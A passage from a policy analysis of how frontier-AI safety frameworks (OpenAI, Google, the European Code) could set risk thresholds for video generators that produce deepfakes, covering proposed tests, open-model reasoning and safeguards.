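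In a crisis, the danger depends on how long a fake can circulate before anyone can show that it's false. A company could stage a mock emergency, have someone make a clip from early news reports, and time how long professional checkers took to reject it without a watermark. The result would depend on the checkers as well as the model, but it would measure the loss of evidence more directly than a survey of casual viewers. The test could also show progress between models. For example, PolitiFact advised readers that some generators could make clips of only eight seconds, but short length becomes a less useful clue as generators make longer clips.

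A threshold could combine several of these measures. A model might reach it if an untrained person could use the model to make a video of a private individual within an hour, colleagues accepted the video as often as a real one, and checkers couldn't reject it within a day. Some free tools may already be that good, in which case the threshold would only confirm an existing danger.

### Whether open models make the danger old

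OpenAI's 2025 criteria require a danger to be "net new" compared with the tools of about 2021. Skilled people could make a convincing fake of a film star then, but it took a good impersonator and weeks of work. By that standard, cheap fake video is still new, and free models don't change this because they also appeared after 2021. It is also new under Google's comparison with a world without generative AI.

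Free models matter more when a company decides whether to release its own, because Google's framework takes rival models into account at that stage. Users can run some free video models without safeguards, so a company could use this reasoning to justify releasing almost any generator. Small increases from each release also add up. Ten releases that each made convincing fakes 7 percent more common would roughly double the number of fakes, though no single release would look important.

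The European Code limits this kind of drift. A company can treat a new model as "similarly safe" to an older one only if the new model scores at most negligibly higher on the relevant tests and creates no materially different danger. The older model must have passed a full assessment or been on the market before the Code was published.

Safeguards on a company's own generator can still help when free models exist, because many hoaxers use whatever tool is handy. PolitiFact found fake pictures of captured American soldiers that still carried the logo of Google's Gemini. A filter might have blocked these pictures, and the logo helped expose them. A gang preparing another fraud like the one against Arup would have more reason to use a free model, because no company monitors what it makes.
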